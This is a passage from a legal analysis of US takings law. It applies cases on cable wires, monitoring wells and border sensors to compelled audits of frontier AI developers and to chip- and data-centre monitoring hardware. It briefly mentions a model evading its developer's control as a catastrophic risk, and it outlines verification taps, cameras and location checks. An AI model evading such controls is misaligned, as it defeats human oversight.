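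Scalia had a point, since the government normally pays the market price for what it takes, whatever the owner would have done with it. But under the majority's approach, a company would struggle to show that it had lost the readings from a state's sensor because, like Brown's interest, they would not exist without the programme. A trade secret is different because the company had it before the programme.

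### One dollar for a roof

New York's cable commission considered its $1 fee equal to what a landlord would get in a formal condemnation, unless the landlord could show greater damage. Landlords argued for the 5 per cent of revenue that Teleprompter had usually paid before.

The 5 per cent figure was reasonable evidence of a market price, because the company had agreed to pay it. But landlords could charge that much partly because each controlled the only way to reach the tenants in a building, so the figure reflected what access was worth to the company as well as what the landlord gave up.

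After the Supreme Court ruled for Loretto, her case went back to the New York Court of Appeals, which decided in 1983 that the commission should set the compensation, subject to court review. She had asked for damages for trespass instead. The judges allowed that claim only for the period before the law took effect, because afterwards the company had legal authority to be on her roof.

Loretto also argued that the law was invalid because it did not provide for payment in advance. The New York Court of Appeals disagreed, finding it reasonably certain that landlords would be paid because each landlord's compensation would be small, the cable did little damage, the company had offered to post a bond, and the commission could require advance payment or security. The court did strike down the commission's 60-day deadline for claims, which could have barred landlords who never received notice of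 an installation. It added that the legislature would have done better to address compensation expressly.

Loretto established a constitutional right to compensation but left in place the law and the commission's role in setting the amount. New York courts later refused to make the other side pay Loretto's legal fees. A lawsuit over such a sum makes little financial sense for a single landlord, which helps explain why she sued on behalf of a class.

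### Wells that left the owners better off

*Hendler* led to an award of $14,500 and later to a ruling that the government owed nothing, but the two results are easier to reconcile than they seem.

In October 1996, three years before the Federal Circuit ended the case, the trial court found that the twenty wells burdened the land much as buried electric cables or sewer lines would, and it awarded the owners $14,500. The government pointed out that the same opinion had found that the owners benefited from the wells. In November the court withdrew the award and agreed to consider those benefits.

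The trial court's second opinion, from July 1997, which the Federal Circuit later reviewed, explains how the compensation was calculated. The government's appraiser had valued a five-foot square beside each well at the full value of the land, and the rest of the working area and access route at a quarter of it. The total was $14,390, close to the earlier $14,500, but it assumed the land was uncontaminated. Another expert thought the discovery of contamination had cut the land's value by 80 per cent, which reduced the value of the easements to $2,878.

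The owners' appraiser valued the easements at $67,364 in 1983, or $185,000 with interest to 1996. He assumed the government had exclusive use of the land around each well, and he measured 10,000 more square feet than the surveyor had.

The choice of figure did not affect the outcome. Anyone who wanted to build on the land would have needed a study of the contamination, and the government's wells had already supplied one. A private study would have cost at least $100,000, or $195,000 with interest, which was $10,000 more than even the owners' valuation. The Federal Circuit therefore affirmed in 1999 that the owners should receive nothing. The $14,500 never became a final award, and the court did not need to decide whether it was an accurate price for the easements.

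The set-off rule comes from *Bauman v. Ross* (1897), in which the Supreme Court considered land taken for a highway. Widening a street may take a strip from the front of a plot but make the owner's remaining frontage more valuable. Under federal law, a court can subtract that gain from the price of the strip. It can subtract only "special" benefits, which arise from the particular land's relation to the project, not general ones that the whole neighbourhood shares. The owners in *Hendler* argued that information about the groundwater was available to everybody. The Federal Circuit answered that only the owners had received the equivalent of a study of their own land.

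Most states are more generous than the federal rule because they subtract special benefits only from severance damages and pay in full for the part taken. The Federal Circuit acknowledged that the federal rule might seem harsh by modern standards and left any change to Congress. It also recognised that the government cannot deduct the benefit of cleaning up a problem it caused. The United States had not caused the contamination in *Hendler*, but the Army's position at Waverley View would have been much weaker because the waste came from its own base.

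If a federal sensor at the solvent plant saved the company from having to buy its own $50,000 sensor, a court applying this rule might subtract the saving and award nothing for the wall. The government would have to show that the company had avoided the purchase. A claim that monitoring makes the district safer would not be enough, because everyone shares that benefit.

The owners in *Hendler* also claimed more than $1 million in severance damages, or $3.1 million with interest, arguing that the wells and the access order had deterred buyers. The trial court thought the contamination was more likely than the wells to deter buyers. It also found that a developer could fit the wells into car parks or landscaping.

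The trial court valued the easements based on what officials had done on the land, not on everything the order allowed them to do. That approach is open to question after *Cedar Point*, which treats the access right itself as the thing taken. A buyer would care about what inspectors may do in the future as well as what they have already done. But a right that officials rarely use may not reduce the land's price much.

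### Skydivers and motion sensors

According to Courthouse News, the owners in *Otay Mesa* initially claimed more than $23 million in back rent for the Border Patrol's fourteen buried sensors, while the government offered $100 for each of the five parcels.

The trial court first awarded $3,043,051. It treated the easement as temporary, so it based the award on the rent the land could earn for skydiving and parachute training. The Federal Circuit reversed the calculation because the government had called the easement "perpetual," according to Justia's *Otay Mesa Prop. v. United States* (2012). Skydiving rent was also a poor measure of what was owed for a buried box about a foot across, because a parachutist needs the field and the box leaves nearly all of it free.

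The Federal Circuit told the trial court to choose any method that fairly priced what the government had taken, and did not require the before-and-after method. The government had taken a minimally invasive easement that the owners could end by developing the land.

The second trial divided the 897 acres according to their most profitable use. About 278 acres were suitable for industrial development. The owners' appraiser claimed a 10 per cent loss on these, based on earlier testimony and a telephone survey in which he made seven calls and got four replies. The court awarded nothing, because the owners could have the sensors moved once they had a permit to build.

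The other 619 acres were valuable as mitigation land, which developers buy and protect to make up for environmental damage elsewhere. The owners claimed a 40 per cent loss and the government said there was none. The judge thought regulators might refuse to accept land with sensors on it, although the risk was small, and doubted that any owner would take that risk for free. He set the loss at 5 per cent:

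$9,110,400 × 0.05 = $455,520

The Federal Circuit affirmed both results in 2015. The 5 per cent figure looks somewhat arbitrary because neither side's expert proposed it, but a trial judge may reject two extreme valuations and choose a figure between them if the evidence supports it.

The owners did win on interest. The trial court had counted it from August 2008, when the government disclosed the sensors, reasoning that nobody could worry about an unknown risk. The appeals court held that interest ran from the date the sensors first burdened the land, as early as 1999 for some parcels. Otherwise, an agency would gain by keeping its devices secret. The court sent the case back only to calculate the interest.

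### $1.06 a square foot

The owner of Waverley View claimed that the Army's wells had reduced the value of its property by $9.2 million, from $13.04 million to $3.84 million. In the opinion that ELR reproduces, the court rejected both valuations. The higher one depended on the assumptions that the land was uncontaminated and that the base's reputation had not affected the land's price. The lower one depended on the assumption that nobody could build on Phase II, the part with the wells.

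The evidence suggested otherwise. No official had told the owner that it could not build, and the owner had not asked the city how the wells would affect planning approval. A previous owner's consultants had drilled their own monitoring wells there years earlier, and the city had approved plans with those wells in place. The owner also knew about the suspected contamination when it bought the land in 2012.

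The government's appraiser offered two figures of his own. He put the loss at $250,000 if the Army had permanent easements, or $19,000 in rent if the taking had lasted from November 2014 to September 2016. The judge did not adopt the $250,000 either, because the Army had no plans to return. She also noted that both sides had valued the land as of 2013, although the taking began only when the access agreement expired in November 2014. She built her own estimate from parts of both appraisals:

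| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Government appraiser's value for the whole property in May 2013, before the wells | $11,000,000 |
| Add 3 per cent for rising prices up to November 2014 | about $11,500,000 |
| Subtract 72 per cent for contamination, using the owner's expert's figure | $3,220,000 |
| Take Phase II's share of the value | about $1,050,000 |
| Divide by Phase II's 993,882 square feet | $1.06 per square foot |

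The second step contains a small discrepancy. Adding 3 per cent to $11 million gives $11.33 million, and using that figure in the remaining steps would produce about $1.04 per square foot. The discrepancy, if it was an error, slightly favoured the owner.

The judge could not state a total in January 2018 because neither side had measured the ground that the wells and road covered. She ordered them to measure it and to include a reasonable margin for building around the wells. Even a full acre at $1.06 per square foot would have been worth only about $46,000.

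The area a court counts can therefore matter more than the price per square foot. In *Otay Mesa*, the easement let the Border Patrol cross whole parcels and replace its sensors, so the court considered the effect on hundreds of acres. In *Waverley View*, the Army no longer wanted access, and the court counted only the ground under and around what the Army had left behind.

### Claims against the United States

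An owner normally claims compensation from the federal government under the Tucker Act, an 1887 law that lets people sue the United States for money it owes under the Constitution. Claims above $10,000 go to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, where a judge decides without a jury. Federal district courts can also hear smaller claims. The Federal Circuit hears appeals.

The owner has six years to sue. The *Otay Mesa* owners sued too late over patrols and roads, but their claim for the sensors survived. Later events can lead to a new lawsuit. One of those owners sued again over increased patrols and the placement of tracking equipment, as the Court of Federal Claims describes in *Rancho Vista del Mar v. United States*.

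An owner who wins against the United States can recover reasonable legal fees under a federal statute on property acquisition. This matters for small devices because the lawyers may cost far more than the land is worth. Owners can also bring a class action in the Court of Federal Claims, but each has to opt in. The Treasury can pay final judgments from a standing fund for claims against the government, so an agency's programme can create a large bill even if the agency doesn't have the money in its own budget.

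The Tucker Act lets owners claim money but does not generally let them stop the programme. The owners in *Hendler* could not have used it to have the wells removed.

### Claims against states and towns

Until 2019, an owner with a takings claim against a town generally had to seek compensation under state law before going to federal court. If the owner lost in state court, the federal court usually had to accept that result, so many owners never got a federal hearing.

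The Supreme Court ended this requirement in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), which involved both access and inspections. A Pennsylvania township required owners of cemeteries, including small private ones, to open them to the public during the day. It also let officers enter any property to look for graves. Rose Mary Knick sued after an officer found what he said were old grave markers on her 90 acres of farmland.

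The Court held 5–4 that a government violates the Constitution as soon as it takes property without paying, even if the owner could obtain the money later. Knick could therefore sue the township in federal court immediately under section 1983, the federal civil-rights statute. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that a government with a reliable procedure for paying has not yet denied anyone just compensation. Her reading fits the words of the clause reasonably well, but under the old rule owners could lose their federal claim by following the required procedure.

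*Knick* helps owners most against cities and counties, because states have sovereign immunity, which normally prevents an owner from suing them for money in federal court. An owner whose property a state agency has taken therefore usually brings an inverse condemnation claim in state court. In *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), where landowners blamed a state highway barrier for flooding, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the Takings Clause by itself creates a right to sue for compensation, because Texas law already gave the owners a way to claim it.

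### When a court will stop the programme

Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Knick* that courts have no basis for forbidding a taking if the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation. An injunction would usually give the owner more than the Takings Clause requires. The Tucker Act provides an adequate way to claim compensation for takings by most federal programmes, and nearly every state provides one too.

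*Cedar Point* seems to depart from this, since the growers asked only for a court order and Roberts did not explain why they could get one. The Supreme Court sent the case back without setting a remedy, and no court had to price three hours of access a day. The decision therefore gives little guidance on what an inspector's right of access is worth or whether a state that offers to pay may keep its inspections.

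Owners have a better chance of an injunction when they object to a problem that compensation would not fix. An inspection may violate the Fourth Amendment, a taking may serve no public use, or an agency may have no legal authority for its demand, as in the charter-boat case.

An owner can also refuse to comply and raise the takings claim when the government tries to collect a fine. The Hornes did this with their raisins, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that they did not have to pay first and then sue to get the money back. They won two years later, but a company that copied them would owe the fine if a court found no taking. Most companies would be safer complying under protest and then suing.

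### A statute that planned for claims

Congress addressed many of these problems in advance in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The treaty bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants to check that nobody is making the weapons. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

Under the Act, the US government must first ask the plant's owner or operator for consent, which they may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative search warrant from a judge. To get it, the government must explain why the treaty covers the plant and how the plant was selected, much as an inspector must under *Camara*. The Act is stricter about challenge inspections, which take place when another country alleges a violation. If the owner refuses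 one, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

Because of the warrants, most visits should fall within the takings exception for lawful searches. The Act also forbids the government, for any purpose related to the treaty, to make anyone give up a constitutional right as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. So Congress chose not to rely on licence conditions, the other main defence for inspections.

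Because OPCW inspectors are not federal employees, the government might have argued that it was not responsible for what they took, as it argued about California's wells in *Hendler*. The Act prevents that argument by letting an owner sue the United States for a taking by an OPCW inspector as well as one by a federal official. It also treats what inspectors and officials do under the Act as done for a public purpose. The claims go to the same courts as ordinary Tucker Act claims, with the same $10,000 dividing line.

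The owner must give the government a year's notice before suing in the Court of Federal Claims. During that year, the government has to pursue whatever diplomatic and other remedies it considers appropriate. The year does not count towards the time limit for filing the lawsuit.

The Act's rules on proof are mainly about trade secrets. The owner must present initial evidence that an inspector took or disclosed confidential business information without authority, and the United States must then disprove the claim. This helps the owner substantially, because it may know that a competitor has suddenly learned its process but be unable to question an inspector who has returned to another country. The court also considers how valuable the information was, whether it was already available elsewhere, and whether similar technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

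The Act is useful mainly because it settles in advance who pays if an inspection goes wrong, which the New York legislature had failed to do for cable television. It does not declare that inspections are takings or set a price for them. An owner who complained only that inspectors had walked through the plant under a valid warrant would probably receive nothing.

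## How would auditors' access to AI companies and data centres be classified?

Illinois appears to be the only state that requires independent audits of AI developers. Those audits are probably not takings, because the developer hires the auditor and decides whether anyone enters its premises. A law that gave officials or auditors their own right to enter would be a per se taking under *Cedar Point* unless an exception applied. No court seems to have ruled on either kind of access, so the classifications below are predictions from cases about other businesses.

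### What the law requires so far

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law in July 2026. Its audit rules apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it follows the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risks.

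The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as limiting note-taking or requiring the auditor to read the material on its premises. The Act therefore compels the developer to show materials but lets it decide whether the auditor enters a building. The audit provision does not mention remote access. The Act does not define "materials", so an auditor might argue that the word includes the model itself.

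Officials see less than the auditor does, because the developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the copy of the report it sends to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If the developer skips the audit, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

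California and New York also have laws on frontier AI, but neither requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois Act generally follows the other two states' laws apart from the audits, so the RAISE Act probably works mainly through documents too.

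California's governor signed two more laws in September 2026, but both are mainly about the auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one or undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Developers do have some incentive to take part, because if somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under one of the standards the agency identifies is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

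The other California law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers, and they must meet independence standards, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Virginia has also created a framework for verification organisations, enacted in April according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026). None of these three laws appears to give anyone a right to enter a developer's offices or log in to its systems.

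In July, DLA Piper (2026) described a congressional discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". The federal government would license verification organisations, and large developers would hire them for audits. As described, this resembles the Illinois model more than a government inspection. Illinois would let developers follow a federal law instead of its own if the federal law required comparable audits and the state designated it as equivalent.

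Some companies have promised access that no law requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Both companies were among the six that signed a White House accord later that month. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

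Voluntary promises to admit evaluators take no property, because the company can still refuse. That could change if Congress made access compulsory, since *Florida Power* concerned only voluntary agreements. A government evaluator who stayed after a company withdrew its permission would raise the same problem as the wells at Waverley View.

### Five kinds of access

The table gives the likely answer for each kind of access, assuming that the law compels it.

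| Access | What decides the case | Likely answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by a firm the developer hires | *Penn Central* test | No taking | High |
| Annual visit by officials | *Cedar Point* and its exceptions | No taking if officials get a warrant when refused, or if the visit is a valid licence condition | Fairly high |
| Unannounced visit without a warrant | Whether the industry is closely regulated (*Burger* and *Patel*) | A taking if officials have a continuing right to make such visits and no licence condition covers them | Low |
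| Government evaluator permanently on site | *Loretto*, *Cedar Point* and the licence exception | A taking without a licence, probably not with one | Moderate |
| Remote access to model weights | *Monsanto* | No taking while the weights stay confidential | Moderate, and low if the government keeps a copy |

The hired audit gives no outsider a right to enter, although it does compel a developer to let somebody in or pay a penalty, and the developer could object on that ground. After 1996, electricity companies had to accept cables from companies they had not chosen, whereas a developer in Illinois can turn away every auditor except the one it hires, and can show that auditor its records in a rented meeting room. Wilson Sonsini (2026) also describes an express bar on private lawsuits to enforce the Act, so an auditor the developer shut out could not sue under the Act to get in.

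The developer's remaining complaint is about cost. Suppose the audit costs $5 million a year and the company is worth $10 billion. At the 8 per cent return used for the solvent plant, the audit would reduce the company's value by $62.5 million, or about 0.6 per cent. After *Eastern Enterprises*, some judges might reject the claim without considering that calculation.

An annual visit by officials is different because the state would have its own right to return every year. That access right would be a taking unless an exception applies. If the developer refuses entry, officials can ask for a warrant under *Camara* by showing that they visit every large developer in turn. With a warrant, the search would be lawful and the state would owe no compensation. Officials who came to read safety records could still exceed their authority by searching the payroll office.

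An unannounced inspection can be lawful, since a judge can issue a warrant before the developer knows about the visit. But if a law lets officials enter without a warrant, an emergency or the developer's consent, the state would have to show that frontier AI development is a closely regulated industry, which is doubtful for reasons discussed below.

If the law reserves a room for a permanent on-site evaluator, the room looks like a permanent physical occupation under *Loretto*. If the evaluator has only a pass and sits at any free desk, the arrangement looks more like an access right under *Cedar Point*. Either would be a per se taking unless an exception applied, and the search exception fits poorly because the evaluator's search has no end date.

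A licence would help the government defend placing a permanent evaluator in an AI company's office, as it does with resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The government could argue that developers change their models between annual visits, so only a permanent evaluator can track the changes. But an AI company's office is not dangerous in the way a reactor is, and the evaluator might learn just as much by logging in from elsewhere. A court could therefore find a permanent on-site evaluator disproportionate even if it accepted regular visits.

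The compensation for the desk would be small. At an annual rent of $60 per square foot, a 150-square-foot office would cost the government $9,000 a year. The developer would probably care much more about what the evaluator could see.

### Looking at the weights from outside

Auditors with remote access do not enter the building, so the developer's best claim usually concerns its trade secrets. Musser explains that trade secret law is often the only protection for what AI companies develop. Copyright requires a human author, which model weights lack because they come from a mathematical process, and patents do not cover abstract ideas. If the government published the weights, the developer could lose nearly all its legal protection for them.

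An evaluator who only sends the model questions does not see the weights. Even this access carries some risk, because someone who can observe a model's inputs and outputs can train a cheaper model to imitate it, as Musser notes. Confidentiality rules should therefore cover the model's answers as well as its weights.

An evaluator who examines the weights on the developer's own servers sees the secret itself. But a duty of confidentiality keeps it secret, just as it would if an inspector learned the solvent company's formula.

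The developer's claim is strongest if the government keeps a copy of the weights. Unlike the Hornes, who would have lost their raisins, the developer would still have its weights, but it would no longer control every copy, and one leak could destroy the secret. The developer could argue that the government appropriates the weights as soon as it copies them, but a court would more likely wait to see what the government did with the copy. In *Monsanto*, the EPA already held the company's data, and the Supreme Court asked whether the agency had disclosed them or used them for competitors.

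Testing a model can also use a lot of the developer's computing power. Suppose a law lets a government evaluator run tests on 1,000 of the developer's chips for 30 days, and the developer could otherwise rent them out for $2 an hour each:

1,000 × 720 hours × $2 = $1.44 million

If the government required tests to be run on a developer's chips, the developer could argue that this amounts to borrowing its machines, and *Horne* protects personal property from physical takings. The government would reply that nobody has removed the chips and that running a required test is a burden of regulation. Both sides would struggle to find a close precedent, but the developer's argument is stronger if officials control the chips than if its own staff run the tests.

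### Is frontier AI a closely regulated industry?

The best argument that AI is a closely regulated industry is the danger it poses. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The examples include expert help with a biological or nuclear weapon and a model that evades its developer's control. If a junkyard is dangerous enough to justify warrantless inspections, a company that might cause such harm surely could be too. The audit rules also cover only companies with very high revenue, which should expect special rules. And *Burger* shows that an industry can qualify even if its rules are fairly new.

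In *Burger*, the Supreme Court treated vehicle dismantling as a branch of a trade that New York had regulated for many years. Frontier AI is not obviously a branch of any such trade. Illinois's audits do not start until 2028, and a trial court in the Kansas kennel case thought that even 34 years of regulation was not enough. The kind of regulation also matters, because a company that has to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor has little reason to expect officials to inspect its premises.

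The government would also have to show that warrantless visits are necessary. It could argue that a developer with advance notice might delete test results or alter its logs. The developer could answer that the law can require it to keep records, and that a judge can approve a surprise visit. Illinois's choice of hired auditors makes it harder for the government to claim that only warrantless entry will work.

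The argument against treating AI as a closely regulated industry seems stronger for now. There also appears to be no AI statute that limits the time, place and scope of warrantless inspections, as *Burger* requires. A federal licensing system with regular inspections might change the answer after some years, but Congress cannot create a history of close regulation simply by passing a law.

### When the auditor is a private firm

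A state might appoint a private firm to audit every developer and give the firm a right to enter their offices. Developers could then no longer choose their auditor, and the firm's visits might not fall within the exception in *Cedar Point* for "government searches". The firm's employees would resemble the union organisers in that case, who were also private people with a legal right to enter.

*Applying the Takings Clause to Regulatory Access*, law professor Michael Harper's essay in The Regulatory Review, suggests that Chief Justice Roberts may have meant to distinguish public officials from private parties who help carry out a regulatory scheme. Harper thought this distinction might confine the decision to union organising. But it could also extend the decision's effect to AI audits, because legislatures have so far preferred private auditors to officials.

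The state's best reply is that the auditing firm is acting for the government. In *Hendler*, the federal government was responsible for wells that California had drilled under a federal order. If an appointed auditor's entry counts as the government's when an owner claims compensation, it should also count as such when a court decides whether a search was lawful. But the auditor would then need a warrant whenever an official would.

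The purpose of the visit also helps the state, because a safety audit addresses a risk to the public and, in Roberts's view, the union visits did not. Harper asks why farm workers' safety should count for less than other public risks. That is a fair criticism of the distinction, but it does not weaken the case for AI audits.

The state could avoid much of this uncertainty by making access a condition of a licence, because the licence exception does not depend on whether the visitor is an official. The disputed conditions in *Nollan* and *Dolan* would have let in the general public, but they failed for other reasons. The condition in *Nollan* did not serve the purpose of the permit, and the city in *Dolan* had not shown that its conditions were roughly proportionate to the project's impact.

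### A duty without a licence

Illinois will soon have a requirement close to a licence. From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has paid a fee and filed a current disclosure statement covering matters such as its identity, offices and owners. Roberts included "registration" among the benefits that a government can make conditional on access, so this filing might qualify as one.

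However, the audit is not a condition of the filing. A May version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) set a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file and a separate, larger one for missing an audit, so a developer could miss its audit and still have a valid filing. This does not endanger the current law, because an audit by a hired firm needs no exception. It would matter if Illinois later gave officials or its own auditors a right to enter.

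A developer could also argue that building AI models, like selling raisins, is ordinary business rather than a special benefit. The state would answer that it could forbid a company to deploy a model that might help kill dozens of people, so it may ask for a way to check the model first. This reasoning, from *Nollan*, is more convincing for the most powerful models than for ordinary software. A licence for every company that uses a chatbot would be much harder to defend as a reason to enter its offices.

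### Whose right to exclude?

Developers often train and run their models in rented data centres. A law that gives auditors access to these buildings may therefore affect both the developer and the data centre's operator, and who can object will depend partly on the contract between them.

A developer that leases a whole building or hall normally possesses it and can keep others out, sometimes even the landlord. Its lease is property, as the wartime warehouse case showed, so the developer would have the main claim if a law gave inspectors a right to enter. The landlord might have a smaller claim if that right continued after the lease ended.

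In a colocation centre, customers own their servers but rent space for them in a hall that the operator controls, perhaps inside a locked cage. The contract may be a lease of the cage or only permission to keep equipment there. If it only gives permission, the operator probably holds the right to exclude people from the hall. The customer could still object if an inspector opened or removed a server, because the customer owns it.

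A developer that rents computing time from a cloud company usually owns neither the data centre nor the machines, so it could hardly claim that an inspector had invaded its premises. It would have to base a takings claim on its trade secrets, including any model weights stored there. The cloud company could claim that the law had taken its right to exclude others from its property.

This division complicates licensing, because a developer that accepts inspections in return for a licence gives up only its own objections. The data-centre operator has received no licence and has not agreed to inspections, so it could still bring a claim under *Cedar Point*, even if the inspectors are interested only in its customer. The operator's consent may not be enough either, because a landlord cannot normally agree to a search of a room that a tenant controls.

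The legislature could also license the larger data centres, or require licensed developers to use only sites whose operators have agreed to inspections. The operator could then choose whether to accept inspections, and would probably receive a higher rent as compensation. A state would also have the problem that its officials usually cannot enter a building in another state. Auditing documents avoids that problem, since the developer can bring the records to the auditor.

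### Drafting choices that reduce the risk

A legislature takes the least risk of a taking if it lets developers hire their own auditors and choose where the review takes place, but the auditor then depends on the developer for its fee. Illinois tries to limit this dependence by forbidding financial interests between the two and fees that depend on the audit's results. A legislature that does not trust these safeguards could instead pay the auditor from an industry levy, but the more control it takes over the choice of auditor, the more the audit looks like government access.

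If officials need to enter a site, the statute should let them seek a warrant whenever the developer or data-centre operator refuses. It should also specify which places they may visit and what they may examine. Congress did much of this for international inspections of chemical plants. A legislature that prefers licensing should make inspection an express condition of the licence. Illinois has not made its audit an express condition of its filing.

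A promise of secrecy prevents some claims and strengthens others. Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that reach state officials from its freedom of information law. This makes the audit easier to defend. But a developer could later point to the exemption as a guarantee like the one in *Monsanto*, so the state might have to pay compensation if it changed the law and published old reports. The state could reduce that risk by stating from the start when it may disclose a serious danger to the public.

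The statute should also say how a developer can claim compensation. In *Monsanto*, as Musser explains, the Supreme Court accepted a system that required pesticide companies to arbitrate the value of their data before they could go to court. A similar procedure for AI audits would make a judge less likely to block the whole programme over one disputed disclosure. It would also let the parties argue about the value of model weights in private, since a public trial could reveal the secret the developer is trying to protect.

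## How would monitoring hardware in data centres and chips be classified?

A government-owned instrument in a private server rack would probably be a per se taking under *Loretto*, however small it is. If the operator has to buy the instrument, or the law requires a reporting function inside the operator's own chips, a court would probably apply the *Penn Central* test and find no taking. The hardest case is software that an outsider controls and that uses part of a chip somebody already owns.

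### What researchers have proposed

Much of the detailed work on monitoring hardware concerns how countries could check one another's compliance with an AI agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches a system of network taps, instruments that record some of the data passing through a connection. A verifier would make sure that taps covered every AI chip, or at least every server, and that nobody could tamper with them unnoticed. The taps would log random samples of all data going in and out. The verifier would also have to check that the chips were not exchanging much data by another route.

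Tapping a chip's links to its memory or to other chips would be very difficult. Network cards and switches are farther from the chip and easier to reach, but a tap there captures less data, which may limit its value.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers cameras and guarded entrances. Data centres already have fences and cameras, which inspectors could monitor jointly with the operator. Inside the building, according to the paper, international inspectors would more likely install their own cameras, pointed at the chips to show whether anybody removed, added or modified them.

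A chip can also help to prove its location without any new part. A server in a known place sends it a message, and the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres:

10 ms × 300 km per ms ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

This can help rule out a distant country, but it does not identify a building.

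The proposals leave some questions of ownership open, so the table below gives the most natural arrangement for each device.

| Device | Likely owner | Where it sits | Can the operator remove it? | What leaves the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | The verifier, or the operator if the law makes it buy one | On server or switch connections | Not without permission or an approved replacement | Samples of traffic, or the results of checks on them |
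| Power meter | The verifier or the operator | On the rack's power supply | Not without permission or an approved replacement | Readings of power use |
| Inspectors' camera | The inspectors | In the hall, facing the chips | No | Pictures of equipment and perhaps staff |
| Seal | The inspectors | On the rack door | Only by breaking it | Nothing until somebody checks it |
| Location function | The chip's owner | In the chip's software or firmware | Perhaps technically, but not lawfully | The chip's identity and response time |
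| Workload function | The chip's owner | In the chip's software, firmware or circuits | Perhaps technically, but not lawfully | A summary of what the chip has computed |

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a bill meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China and other restricted countries. It was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee then gave the last approval it needed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

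In June, the Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga proposed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers circulated revisions in November, so the final wording may differ from earlier versions.

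That term covers much more than hardware. A mechanism could be a periodic audit or stock count at the customer's site, periodic confirmation from a reliable company that every chip is accounted for, or a location check of the kind described above. Commerce could also accept other methods that work. The Act might therefore lead to few new devices or none.

Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, physical changes to hardware for checking location, or any mechanism on chips in the United States. But this does not forbid Commerce from requiring them, and the text leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

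*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic who disclaims legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits. A smuggler with advance notice could move chips before the auditors arrived. Surprise would make the audits more useful but matter little to a takings claim, because a taking under *Cedar Point* depends on whether outsiders have a right to enter.

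### Checks on data centres abroad

Export rules have already tied chip sales to inspections. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, let data centres abroad apply for approval to receive controlled chips. An approved data centre might have to allow on-site inspections by US officials, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. The bureau ended the programme in November 2026, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

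Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule now requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other restricted countries. The rule appears to rely mainly on licences and customer checks, not on routine visits by officials.

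Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, has meanwhile introduced its own monitoring. On 30 November it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software lets Nvidia verify chips' identity and location when US officials carry out inspections, and Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

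A condition that a private seller chooses to impose is not a taking. The customer can refuse the deal, just as the utility in *Florida Power* could refuse to lease its poles. If Commerce ordered Nvidia to impose the condition, a customer could argue that the government was responsible for it, as it was for the wells California installed in *Hendler*.

Many customers abroad could not bring that claim. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), the Federal Circuit rejected a takings claim over a cafeteria in Uzbekistan because its owner, who was not American, had no substantial connection to the United States. A Malaysian company with a data centre in Malaysia might fail for the same reason, but an American company with a data centre there would be in a much better position.

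### An instrument in the rack

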